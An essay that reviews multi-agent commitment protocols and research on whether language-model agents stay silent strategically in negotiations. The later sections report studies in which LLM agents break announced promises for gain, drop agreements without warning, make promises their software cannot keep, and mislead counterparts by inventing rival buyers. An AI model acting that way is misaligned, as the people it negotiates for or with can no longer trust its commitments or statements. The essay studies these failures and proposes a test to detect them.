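In a market, an agent can make money by staying silent while someone else has to keep an offer open, and in simple cases the gain is easy to calculate. The assistants that Wei and colleagues tested had nothing to gain by staying silent.

### The price of waiting

In FIPA's Contract Net protocol, a bid binds the carrier, but the buyer has no deadline for accepting or rejecting it. Take a buyer that holds a bid of 100 euros at noon on Tuesday and sees a 40% chance that another carrier will offer 90 euros by noon on Thursday. If the cheaper offer comes, the buyer saves 10 euros. If it doesn't, the buyer accepts the first bid, as it could have done on Tuesday. To the buyer, waiting is therefore worth

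0.4 × (100 − 90) = 4 euros

and it costs nothing.

The carrier has to keep a truck free while the buyer stays silent. Say there is a 50% chance that it has to turn down another load that would have earned it 15 euros. The wait then costs the carrier 0.5 × 15 = 7.5 euros on average. It still earns its profit on the crate if the buyer accepts, but it gets nothing if the 90-euro offer arrives. The carrier's loss is larger than the 4 euros the buyer stands to gain, but the buyer has no reason to take it into account. If five carriers in the same position have all bid, they lose an average of 37.5 euros in other work between them for the same gain to the buyer.

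An expiry time on the bid shortens the wait. Suppose both chances are spread evenly over the 48 hours and the bid lapses at six on Tuesday evening. The buyer's chance of a cheaper offer in the six hours before then is 5%, which is worth 0.5 euros to it, and the carrier's expected cost falls to about 0.94 euros. The buyer will probably still wait the full six hours, because waiting costs it nothing. If it hasn't replied when the bid lapses, it loses the 100-euro bid and may end up with no truck.

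A holding fee charges the buyer for keeping the bid open. This buyer gains 4 euros by waiting, so with a fee of 5 euros, or any fee above 4, it does better to decide at once. With a fee of 3 euros it would wait and gain 1 euro, and the carrier would still be 4.5 euros short. A buyer with a 60% chance of the cheaper offer would gain 6 euros by waiting, so it would pay the 5-euro fee and leave the carrier 2.5 euros short. A fee of 7.5 euros covers the carrier's whole loss, and only a buyer that gains more from waiting than the carrier loses will pay it.

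The buyer must owe the fee whether or not it accepts the bid. If the carrier refunded the fee on acceptance, the buyer would pay only when it had already received the 90-euro offer, and any fee below 10 euros would still leave it better off for waiting. A single carrier that charged a fee might lose work to rivals that held their bids open for free, so the marketplace may have to set the fee for all carriers.

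The same reasoning applies to a carrier that leaves the buyer's request unanswered until noon. The carrier can avoid the 5-euro charge for breaking a duty to answer by refusing at 11:59, so it pays nothing for the delay. It would pay for the delay if the charge grew with each hour the buyer waited.

### The eager bidder problem

A carrier can try to avoid the cost of an idle truck by offering the same truck to several buyers and hoping that only one accepts. *The eager bidder problem* (Schillo, Fischer and Kray, 2001) describes the dilemma this creates. A bidder that reserves its resources early may turn away other work and then lose the auction, while one that reserves them late may win more tasks than it can carry out. The paper discusses an ad hoc solution, two more complex strategies and a statistical method, and concludes that none is best in every setting.

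A cautious bidder reserves a truck for every bid. Schillo, Fischer and Knabe (2001), in *The Contract-Net with Confirmation Protocol*, estimate how much capacity this wastes when 100 buyers each have one task and 100 bidders can each do one. If the deadlines leave each bidder time for only one bid, they put its chance of winning at about 0.64. They don't show the calculation, but bidders choosing buyers at random would produce a similar figure. The chance that all 100 bidders pass over a particular buyer would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. Around 63 buyers would therefore receive at least one bid and hire someone, while some 37 trucks would stand idle and 37 crates would have no carrier, even though nobody is holding out for a better deal.

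Overbooking is the opposite policy. Schillo and colleagues compare it to the statistical methods airlines use, which need data collected over a long period and sometimes leave passengers without a seat.

One proposed protocol postpones the commitment. Carriers send non-binding bids, and the buyer ranks them and asks the best bidder to confirm. If that carrier refuses or does not answer by a second deadline, the buyer asks the next one. The first carrier to agree is bound, the buyer rejects the others, and an acceptance message then starts the job. A carrier with one truck can safely bid for every crate on the market, because it commits only when a buyer asks for confirmation. The protocol adds two messages if the best bidder agrees, and up to 2n messages with n bidders if they all refuse.

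The buyer can no longer hold five trucks for free, but a carrier asked to confirm can now wait until the second deadline, see whether a better load turns up, and then refuse without penalty. If a buyer starts asking five bidders in turn at noon, and each takes its full hour to refuse, the buyer learns at five o'clock that it has no truck. Carriers can also bid low just to be first in the queue, since a bid no longer commits them to its price. The two deadlines cover bids and confirmations but not the message that starts the job, so a buyer could still keep the one carrier that has agreed waiting.

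Schillo and colleagues also extend the protocol to firms that negotiate through a head agent and pass the work to members or subcontractors. If a freight firm's cheapest driver is no longer free when the buyer asks for confirmation, the firm may answer with a second price, often a higher one, but only once another driver has committed to the job. The buyer can still reject this price, so the second driver has to stay available while the buyer compares offers. The original protocol was meant to spare bidders from having to do this.

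The overhead of postponing commitment is known for a related design, the extended contract net, in which agents make temporary bids and can update them before the final allocation. In *Negotiation Protocol Comparison for Task Allocation in Highly Dynamic Environments*, Noack, Marsh and Shekh (2015) simulated a team of agents dividing a set of stationary targets among themselves, and ran each variation 1,000 times. The table compares the extended and ordinary contract nets when nothing goes wrong.

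| Measure | Contract net | Extended contract net |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of an auction, in steps of simulated time | 2.00 | 3.24 |
| Messages with 20 agents and 20 tasks | 833 | 1,636 |
| Messages with 100 agents and 100 tasks | 19,592 | 40,158 |
| Tasks completed | 99.97% | 99.98% |

The second phase roughly doubled the traffic and made the length of an auction harder to predict. About 17% of the extended auctions took more than three steps, and the longest took 188. The experiment measured no offsetting benefit, but it could hardly have found one. Noack and colleagues assumed that agents were cooperative and honest and did not schedule their work in advance, so no agent had a better job to wait for.

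In another test, the researchers destroyed agents that had just won a task. None of the five protocols tested recovered, and the tasks stayed undone. The researchers suggest that the auctioneer offer a task again if it receives no message for a set period, or that separate agents watch for failures. Such a time-out would also help a buyer whose carrier had dropped the job without notice.

The carrier in the example lacks the protection of a time limit on its bid or a commitment from the buyer in return. *Incremental Negotiation and Coalition Formation for Resource-bounded Agents*, by Ortiz, Hsu and colleagues, describes preliminary work on "time-bounded commitment networks", which extend the contract net with a form of reciprocal commitment. Their agents are cooperative too, so the work does not test whether such commitments would stop a self-interested buyer from stalling.

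### Paying to leave a commitment

Selling the right to leave is another way to deal with better offers that arrive later. Sandholm and Lesser (2001), in *Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach*, propose a contract with four parts:

(work, price, a, b)

Here a is the buyer's penalty and b is the carrier's. Either side may leave at any time, without giving a reason, by paying its penalty to the other. A contract could instead list every future event that would excuse a party, but the list might become enormous. Some events are also visible to only one side, which might lie about them. Under a levelled contract, a carrier that finds a better load can leave by paying b, without having to prove that it found one.

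This also eases the eager bidder problem. A carrier with one truck can accept several jobs that have low penalties for withdrawing, then pay to withdraw from all but one.

One of Sandholm and Lesser's proofs contains an example that fits the crate. Without a deal, the buyer would find another carrier at a price between 0 and 100 euros, and the carrier would find another load that pays between 0 and 110 euros, with every price in each range equally likely. Before they know their outside offers, the two cannot agree on any fully binding price, because the buyer won't pay more than the average of its range, 50 euros, and the carrier won't take less than the average of its own, 55 euros.

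The buyer and the carrier can agree on a levelled contract with a price of 52.5 euros and a penalty for leaving of 30 for the buyer and 20 for the carrier. Each side then learns its own outside offer, and the carrier decides first whether to leave. On average the buyer pays about 45.8 euros instead of 50, and the carrier receives about 61.7 instead of 55. Both gain because each can still take an unusually good outside offer and compensate the other.

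The penalties can vary widely and still leave both parties better off with the contract. If the price stays at 52.5 and the buyer's penalty is so high that the buyer never leaves, the carrier's penalty can be anywhere between 2.5 and about 34 euros. Below that range the buyer gets too little compensation, and above it leaving is too expensive for the carrier to do it often enough.

But the right to leave creates a new reason to keep quiet. The buyer leaves if it finds a truck for less than 22.5 euros, which happens 22.5% of the time, and the carrier then collects 30 euros. A carrier that ignored this possibility would leave for any load that paid more than 72.5 euros, the contract price plus its own penalty. Now let the carrier have an outside offer of 80. If it leaves, it keeps 60 after paying the penalty. If it says nothing, it can expect

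0.225 × (80 + 30) + 0.775 × 52.5 ≈ 65.4 euros

so it waits and hopes that the buyer will leave first. Only an outside offer above about 87 euros makes it leave. On these figures, the carrier's outside offer falls between 72.5 and 87 about 13% of the time, and in all those cases it stays in a contract that it would otherwise have paid to leave. Sandholm and Lesser point out that a contract can even survive when both parties would be better off if either of them paid and left. The averages of 45.8 and 61.7 already allow for this behaviour, so levelled contracts are still worth having.

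An agent pays no penalty for refusing to enter the contract. Sandholm and Lesser call the outcome without a contract the "null deal", in which each side waits for its outside offer. They use the null deal as a baseline, so a contract is acceptable to an agent only if the agent expects to do at least as well under it. A penalty for refusing would lower that baseline, and an agent might then accept a contract that left it worse off than if nobody had approached it. The penalties are also terms of the contract, so neither party owes one until both have agreed.

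That is a good reason not to charge for a refusal, but it also makes delay free. In Sandholm and Lesser's model the parties settle the contract before they learn their outside offers. Unlike a real carrier, neither can delay its answer until it knows more. If the buyer instead makes a binding offer of 52.5 euros that stays open until the carrier has seen its other load, the carrier can take whichever pays more. With the same figures, it earns about 67.5 euros on average, compared with 61.7 under the levelled contract. The buyer pays about 51.2 on average, slightly more than if it had made no offer. By staying silent, the carrier keeps its freedom to choose without the 20-euro penalty it would otherwise have to pay. An expiry date before the carrier learned about the other load would remove this advantage, and a holding fee would make the carrier pay for it.

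### Waiting for the other side to commit first

Two agents can also keep each other waiting when both want the deal. Yolum and Singh (2007), in *Enacting Protocols by Commitment Concession*, describe a merchant that will send goods if the customer pays, and a customer that will pay if the merchant sends the goods. For the crate, the two commitments would be:

C(carrier, buyer, 100 euros paid, crate delivered)

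C(buyer, carrier, crate delivered, 100 euros paid)

Each party waits for the other to act. Neither commitment is detached, so neither party is in violation, however long they wait. If the conditions had deadlines, both commitments would eventually expire with no fault recorded on either side.

Yolum and Singh adapt a method from negotiation theory called monotonic concession, in which each party repeatedly improves its offer to the other. Their agents take turns, and six rules describe the concessions an agent may make. It can:

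- offer a conditional promise ("create-CC");
- answer a conditional promise with one that asks the other side to go first ("challenge");
- answer a conditional promise with an unconditional one ("accept");
- make its own promise unconditional when both sides have made conditional ones ("complement");
- make its own promise unconditional when the other side has already done so ("ponens");
- carry out its promise when both are unconditional ("discharge-C").

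They illustrate the rules with invented values for each stage of a purchase. Applied to the crate, one route to a completed deal looks like this:

| Latest step | Value to buyer | Value to carrier | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The buyer promises to pay if the crate arrives | −0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| The carrier promises to deliver if the buyer pays | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| The carrier makes its promise unconditional | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.75 |
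| The buyer makes its promise unconditional | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| The carrier delivers | 1.50 | 0.00 | 1.50 |
| The buyer pays | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |

Each step leaves the agent that takes it worse off, but the other agent gains more than the first loses. An agent therefore risks less at each step than it would by delivering or paying at the outset with no promise in return.

It also means that the agent whose turn it is always does better, for the moment, by doing nothing. The carrier breaks no promise if it stops after the second row. If the buyer stops after the crate has arrived, it keeps a value of 1.50 instead of 1.00, but it owes an unconditional payment, and the record will show a violation once the payment date has passed. Strictly read, none of the six rules covers this last payment, because "discharge-C" applies only while the other side's promise is still outstanding.

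Yolum and Singh prove that the parties complete a deal if every agent makes one of these concessions at every move. The rules don't require concessions, though, and an agent that trusts the other too little may prefer to stop. The model also ignores message delays and has no rule for an agent that misses its turn. The theorem therefore doesn't protect a buyer whose carrier profits from the delay.

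No agent has to commit first if a third party binds them all at the same time. Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, use this approach in what they call Markov commitment games. In each round, every agent proposes an action for itself. After seeing all the proposals, each agent chooses 1 to commit to the joint plan or 0 to reject it. If all of them choose 1, the environment makes them carry out the plan; otherwise, they are all free to act as they like.

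They analyse the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Both get −1 if they cooperate and −2 if they defect. If only one defects, it gets 0 and the other gets −3, so defecting gives a player a higher score whatever the other does. With joint commitment, however, a player that rejects a plan to cooperate also frees its partner from it. Both then defect, and the player that refused gets −2 instead of −1. Mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium, meaning that neither player gains by changing its behaviour alone. Mutual defection is also still an equilibrium, so the players may settle on the worse outcome.

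Zhu and colleagues then trained agents by trial and error, each seeking only its own reward. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents learned to propose cooperation and commit to it almost every time, and to defect whenever there was no joint commitment. In a second game, where players decide whether to pay into a shared pool, the agents accepted the joint plan more than 99% of the time in groups of 2, 3, 5 and 10. This result came from training that also penalised proposals likely to leave any player worse off than with no agreement.

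The agents in these experiments had to choose 1 or 0, so none of them could stay silent. A marketplace that used the method for the crate would need a rule for missing answers, and the obvious rule is to count an answer still missing at noon as a 0. This follows the view that silence leaves nobody bound. The rule removes the advantage of letting the other side commit first, but not the gain from answering at the last minute. A player who refuses in the Prisoner's Dilemma loses something because it has nobody else to deal with, whereas a carrier with other customers may lose nothing. Larger deals are also more likely to fail by accident. If each of ten agents has an independent 1% chance of crashing before it answers, nearly 10% of joint plans will fail even though every agent wanted them.

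### Evasive tactics under the four views

Besides staying silent, an agent can avoid being bound by agreeing to a commitment and then stopping its antecedent from coming true. For example, the carrier promises to deliver if the buyer pays by Wednesday, then finds a better load and closes the account that was to receive the money. The payment fails, and the commitment expires on Wednesday night. The expired state records that the condition was not met, but not who prevented it. A designer can defend against this by choosing an antecedent that the buyer controls, such as "100 euros deposited with the marketplace by Wednesday".

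The table compares this tactic with four others under each view of silence. "Detects" means that the record shows the tactic as a fault, "deters" means that the rules remove the gain or penalize the tactic, and "permits" means that the rules do neither. The entries assume that every message provably arrived, that the duty to answer has a deadline and a charge for missing it, and that silence counts as consent only under a prior contract.

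| Tactic | Silence is a delay | Silence leaves nobody bound | Silence breaks a duty to answer | Silence counts as consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letting a deadline pass | Permits. A late bidder loses only its chance at the job | Permits. The request ends as it would after a refusal | Detects, and deters through the charge | Deters. The carrier becomes bound |
| Acting without accepting | Permits. FIPA's agree message is optional | Permits. Performing before the time-out fulfils the request | Detects under Flores and Kremer's policies, which still require a reply. Permits under a conversational commitment that performance can satisfy | Deters. Once the deadline passes, the carrier is bound whether it acts or not |
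| Countering without end | Permits where the protocol allows more rounds, since each reply deadline covers one message | Permits. Each new proposal can have its own time-out | Permits, unless the protocol caps counterproposals | Permits. A counter-offer breaks the silence |
| Sending not-understood to void a deal | Permits. FIPA's rule says that ending the interaction may void its commitments | Deters. A debtor has no method for withdrawing once it has accepted | Deters under Flores and Kremer's policies, where removing a commitment takes a proposal and an acceptance | Deters if the contract recognises only a timely refusal |
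| Preventing the antecedent from coming true | Permits. No timer or message type covers it | Permits. The commitment is cancelled whatever the cause | Permits. The carrier has already answered | Permits. Payment is still part of the antecedent |

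## Whether language-model agents stay silent by design or by failure

The commitment literature assumes that agents follow a written strategy. If a carrier's program holds back its answer until 11:59, a programmer wrote that rule, and anyone with access to the code could find it. An agent built on a language model usually contains no such rule. The model generates each message from its input text, so a missing answer may reflect a preference for better loads, a lapse, or a fault in the surrounding software. An experiment can demonstrate strategic silence only if it rules out lapses and software faults.

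### Requests that arrive and go unread

A language model can use only what is in its context, the limited amount of text it processes at one time. In *The Inbox as a Coordination Primitive for LLM Agent Societies*, Sreedhar, Chari and colleagues (2026) simulated societies of up to 16,000 agents that received more messages than they could read. In one test, an agent had to find ten partners among 24 agents that shared its private interest, while unwanted messages flooded every inbox. Agents that read their messages in order of arrival never reached the request for partners.

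The researchers chose the amount of traffic to produce this failure, so their result doesn't measure how often requests go unread in practice. But it shows that a request can arrive and go unanswered even though no program has crashed and no agent has decided to ignore it. An A2A agent's immediate acknowledgement wouldn't reveal the problem, because software can send one before the model has read anything.

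Results improved when recipients read messages that carried a refundable deposit first. Requests then reached about 60% of the suitable partners when the sender knew whom to contact. The sender gets the deposit back if the recipient reads and answers the message, and otherwise loses it. This discourages junk mail, but in the crate example the buyer would lose its deposit as well as its time if the carrier stayed silent. If the carrier could keep the deposit, it would profit from not answering.

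Agents also forgot what others had told them. When an agent organising 20 meetings at once dropped its oldest messages because its memory was full, it proposed, in 97% of cases, times that invitees had already rejected. With the full history, the rate was about 11%. Even with all their earlier replies in view, agents that received invitations offered, in 60% to 69% of cases, times they had already promised to someone else. A carrier's agent with this weakness might promise one truck to two buyers, which would look like deliberate overbooking.

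Other failures lie in the connection or in the model's output. *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) includes a developer's report of A2A communication failing because of a network or proxy problem. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), 46.3% of debates between agents contained at least one response classed as "unknown". Most of these responses were blank or gave reasoning but no definite answer. In debates on MedQA, a set of medical questions, an agent that gave such a response had a definite answer in the next round only 10.7% of the time. Unlike a buyer, an agent debating a medical question has no reason to stall in the hope of a better offer.

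### Promises that nothing can carry out

Suppose the carrier's agent promises on Monday to check its trucks and confirm by noon on Tuesday. If its software runs the model only when a message arrives, and nothing arrives on Tuesday morning, the buyer will hear nothing by noon. In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) call this an empty commitment, a promise of later action that nothing in the agent's tools or software can carry out. They build on the commitments of Singh and of Fornara and Colombetti, and add a feasibility test, which a promise passes if the agent has some way to perform the action within the time allowed once the antecedent holds. Feasibility depends only on how the agent is set up when it makes the promise, so an inspector could predict on Monday that the buyer would hear nothing on Tuesday.

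Tang and colleagues gave models 293 requests for later action, such as reminders, call-backs and notices that a job had finished. They tested five setups: one with no tools, one with basic tools such as a clock, and three that added a scheduler, a memory or a way to pass work to human staff. A response failed if it made an empty promise, claimed an action that had not happened, or promised something feasible without using the tool needed to do it.

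Four open-weight models of 8 to 14 billion parameters failed in 45.9% of responses when they had no tools and no description of their own limits. GPT-6.1 Sol, a much stronger model, failed in 4.4%. Its rate was lower mostly because it said openly that it could not do what the user asked. With a scheduler, the smaller models' failure rate fell to 14.8%, but they still did not call it for 7.6% of the promises that needed it, compared with 1.2% for GPT-6.1 Sol. These last two figures exclude replies that mainly asked the user for details.

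The 45.9% rate is probably an overestimate, because the automatic checker sometimes flagged replies that human annotators considered acceptable. Corrected for those false alarms, the rate is still at least 31.5%. The rate also depends on which requests were tested. The researchers wrote just over half from templates, and these produced more failures than requests taken from real voice-assistant commands.

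Telling the smaller models how their software worked reduced failures from 45.9% to 25.0% when they had no tools, but made no difference when they had a scheduler. Having the model rewrite the replies that the checker flagged worked better, cutting the failure rate without tools by 42.5 percentage points. For the buyer, a carrier that says on Monday that it can't confirm later is much more useful than one that promises to. The models gained nothing from their empty promises, so the silence that would follow is not strategic.

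### Agreements dropped without a word

A carrier can also agree and then change its plans without telling the buyer. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (Yao, Zou and Hawkins, 2026) reports something similar in a two-agent game. Each agent needs resources from a common pool for its private projects. Each sends up to five messages, then submits its purchases without seeing the other's. If together they ask for more of a resource than the pool holds, both earn nothing that round.

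Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash played 720 four-round games, covering every pairing. A language model labelled a round "agreement abandonment" if an agent had said publicly what it would take and then bought something materially different without warning or retraction. This happened in 17.1% of the 2,880 rounds, and in 41.7% of those ending overdrawn. The label covers more than commitments in the usual sense, since even "I'm leaning toward focusing on stone" can count. On a sample of 40 rounds, the labels matched human judgments fairly well (κ = 0.63, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

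Two patterns recur in the transcripts. In one, the agent that proposed a split works out a new plan without referring to its own proposal. In the other, its partner accepts the split, but the proposer then notices an option that would earn it more and takes that instead, like a carrier that finds a better load.

But abandoning an agreement often earned the agent nothing. About 190 of the 492 abandonments came in overdrawn rounds, judging by the published rates. Those agents may have gambled and lost, or they may have lost track of what they had agreed. Yao and colleagues leave it to future work to separate such breakdowns from rational defection. They did test whether the agents knew too little about each other. When they showed one pair of models both sides' projects in advance, the abandonment rate fell only from 14.8% to 13.8%.

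Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, give better evidence about motives because they calculated what each broken promise would pay. They used six one-shot games with known payoffs. The prompt told the model which action it had publicly announced and what the other players had announced, and the model then chose its real action in private. The incentive to deviate is

Γ = (best payoff available if the others keep their word) − (payoff from keeping one's own word)

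Nine models broke the announced promise in 56.6% of scenarios on average, with a range of 29.4% to 68.2% across models. They broke it 72.9% of the time when they could gain by doing so without harming the group, 38.4% when they could gain only at the group's expense, and 19.3% when breaking it helped neither them nor the group. The last figure suggests that some broken promises were probably mistakes or failed attempts to gain.

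The researchers assigned these promises to the models, told each model to maximise its payout, and set no penalty for breaking a promise. A second model scored the written reasoning. According to its scores, most of the models tested usually broke promises with little or no acknowledgement that they were doing so. Shi and colleagues interpret this as unreflective pursuit of the payoff, but note that the written reasoning may omit some of what influenced the choice.

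### Experiments that left no room for silence

The agents in both of these experiments had to act. Yao and colleagues instructed them that their message "MUST NOT be empty", and Shi and colleagues required a choice in every game. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports 11,200 negotiations in which an agent could only make a proposal, consult its user if one was present, or accept. It could delay accepting by making more proposals, but it could not leave a message unanswered.

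Their results are a reason not to infer a motive from bad behaviour. When a user took part, agents were about twice as likely to mislead or improperly pressure the other side, for example by inventing rival buyers. This behaviour was unrelated to how much the agents earned, so it would be wrong to assume that it served their interests. It is easy to make the same mistake about a carrier that doesn't reply by assuming that it gains from staying silent.

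The benchmark in *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) comes closer to allowing delay. An agent negotiates for a person and may choose "none" as its formal move while still sending a message. Some of the scripted opponents stonewall, for instance by falsely claiming that an offer is final and that nobody higher up can review it. The benchmark measures whether the agent takes the matter further, not whether it stalls.

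These experiments show that models forget, lose track of agreements, promise things they cannot do and break promises when they gain from it, but none of them shows an agent staying silent to avoid being bound. A dropped promise doesn't prove a motive, and Wei and colleagues' assistants dropped promises without gaining anything. The experiments also don't rule out strategic silence by language models, because none of them both let a model leave a message unanswered and rewarded it for doing so.

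### Missing replies in Proxifield and GenCoord

Designers of systems built on language models still have to decide what a missing reply means. Tambwekar, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested one such system, Proxifield, on simulated rescue drones. Each agent proposes its next action to a few others, which can accept it, reject it or suggest an alternative. If every recipient accepts, the agent carries out its proposal without calling its model again. If any reply is missing or any recipient objects, the agent's model makes the final choice using the replies that did arrive.

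This treats silence as a delay, as the engineering view does, but the end of a round replaces the timer. The sender can proceed without an answer or change its plan, much as a JADE programmer decides what to do after a timeout. An acceptance does not bind the recipient either, because it only approves what the sender intends to do.

Tambwekar and colleagues also tested what happened when agents went offline permanently. With 25 drones, each with an 80% chance of dropping out by the end, Proxifield kept 73.6% of the reward it earned without failures, while a design with a central coordinator kept 38.8%. The test is weak evidence about unanswered messages, because Proxifield sends proposals only to agents that are still active. The drones also share a goal, so none of them gains by withholding a reply.

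GenCoord, by Zhu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *GenCoord*, adopts the view that silence leaves nobody bound. Two agents in the video game Minecraft each hold information that the other lacks. A proposal states what the sender will do and what it asks its partner to do, and if the two sides' plans are compatible, the system records two commitments:

C(sender, receiver, true, materials received)

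C(receiver, sender, materials received, task completed)

The sender owes the materials unconditionally, while the receiver owes its part only once it has them. A rejection or an unreadable message creates no commitment.

The rule is most explicit in the version that the researchers built for comparison, which lets agents talk in ordinary language. An agent marks its proposal COMMIT, and its partner must either send an ACCEPT_COMMIT that refers to that proposal or submit a matching proposal of its own. Friendly messages without a valid marker don't create a commitment. As with Fornara and Colombetti's precommitments, a partner that stays silent takes on no obligation, although a cap of eight model calls replaces their time-out. GenCoord's tests assumed reliable messaging, and agents in this version reached a commitment in 767 of 768 trials, so the tests barely tested the rule for silence.

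GenCoord can also use a receiver that cannot choose to stay silent. If a request fully specifies the receiver's work, a fixed program can check the request and carry it out without calling a model. The program checks whether the work is valid, not whether the receiver would prefer another job. Like Singh's policy of altruism, this suits two agents with the same goal, but a carrier in a market would want to be able to refuse.

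### A test for strategic silence

An experiment could separate the causes of silence by varying how much an agent gains from staying silent while keeping message loss fixed. A language model would play the carrier and a script would play the buyer, so that the buyer behaves identically in every run, like Liu's scripted opponents. At ten o'clock the buyer offers a job that would earn the carrier a profit of 20 euros, with the offer open until noon. The carrier also learns that there is a 50% chance of another load, worth 50 euros in profit, and that it will know by 11:55 whether that load is available.

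In half of the runs the carrier has one truck. If it accepts the crate at once, it earns 20 euros, and if it refuses at once, it can expect 0.5 × 50 = 25 euros. If it stays silent until 11:55 and then takes the better job available, it can expect

0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 20 = 35 euros

In the other half of the runs, the carrier has two trucks and can take both jobs, so it gains nothing by waiting. Charging the carrier 1 euro in every run if it hasn't answered by eleven would make a prompt answer slightly better for it when it has two trucks.

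The software must run the model every ten minutes, because an agent that runs only when a message arrives cannot choose to answer later. It should also keep the request in the model's context and record blank outputs separately from deliberate choices to wait. The experimenters would decide in advance which messages to drop, and drop the same ones in both halves of the experiment.

The main measure is the share of requests still unanswered at eleven. A strategic carrier would often answer in the end, so counting only the requests that never got a reply would miss most of its delays. Let P₁ be the share with one truck and P₂ the share with two. If lost messages and lapses are equally common in both halves, and no carrier with two trucks waits on purpose, the share of strategic silence among requests that would otherwise have got an answer is

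S = 1 − (1 − P₁) / (1 − P₂)

For example, if 20% of requests go unanswered with one truck and 8% with two, S is 1 − 0.80/0.92, or about 13%. Around 130 runs in each half would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size at the usual 5% significance level.

Three further changes would help to confirm the cause. The table shows what each explanation predicts.

| Cause of silence | The other load becomes more valuable | The buyer repeats its request at 10:30 | Silence at noon counts as a yes |
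|---|---|---|---|
| Lost message | No change | More answers by eleven | No change |
| Request unread or forgotten | No change | More answers by eleven | No change, so the carrier is bound by accident |
| Blank or undecided output | No change | Perhaps a few more answers | No change, so the carrier is bound by accident |
| Strategic silence | More silence at eleven, but only with one truck | Little change | The carrier refuses before noon if it gets the better load |

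The lost-message row assumes that the contract binds the carrier only if it received the request.

The experimenters should run the test both with and without an instruction to maximise profit. The runs with the instruction would show whether a model can work out that silence is profitable, and the runs without it would show whether the model uses silence this way without being told to put profit first. In either case, a positive result would establish only that silence increases with its reward, not that the silence is deliberate. That would be enough for a marketplace choosing its rules, because a charge or a holding fee works by changing the reward.
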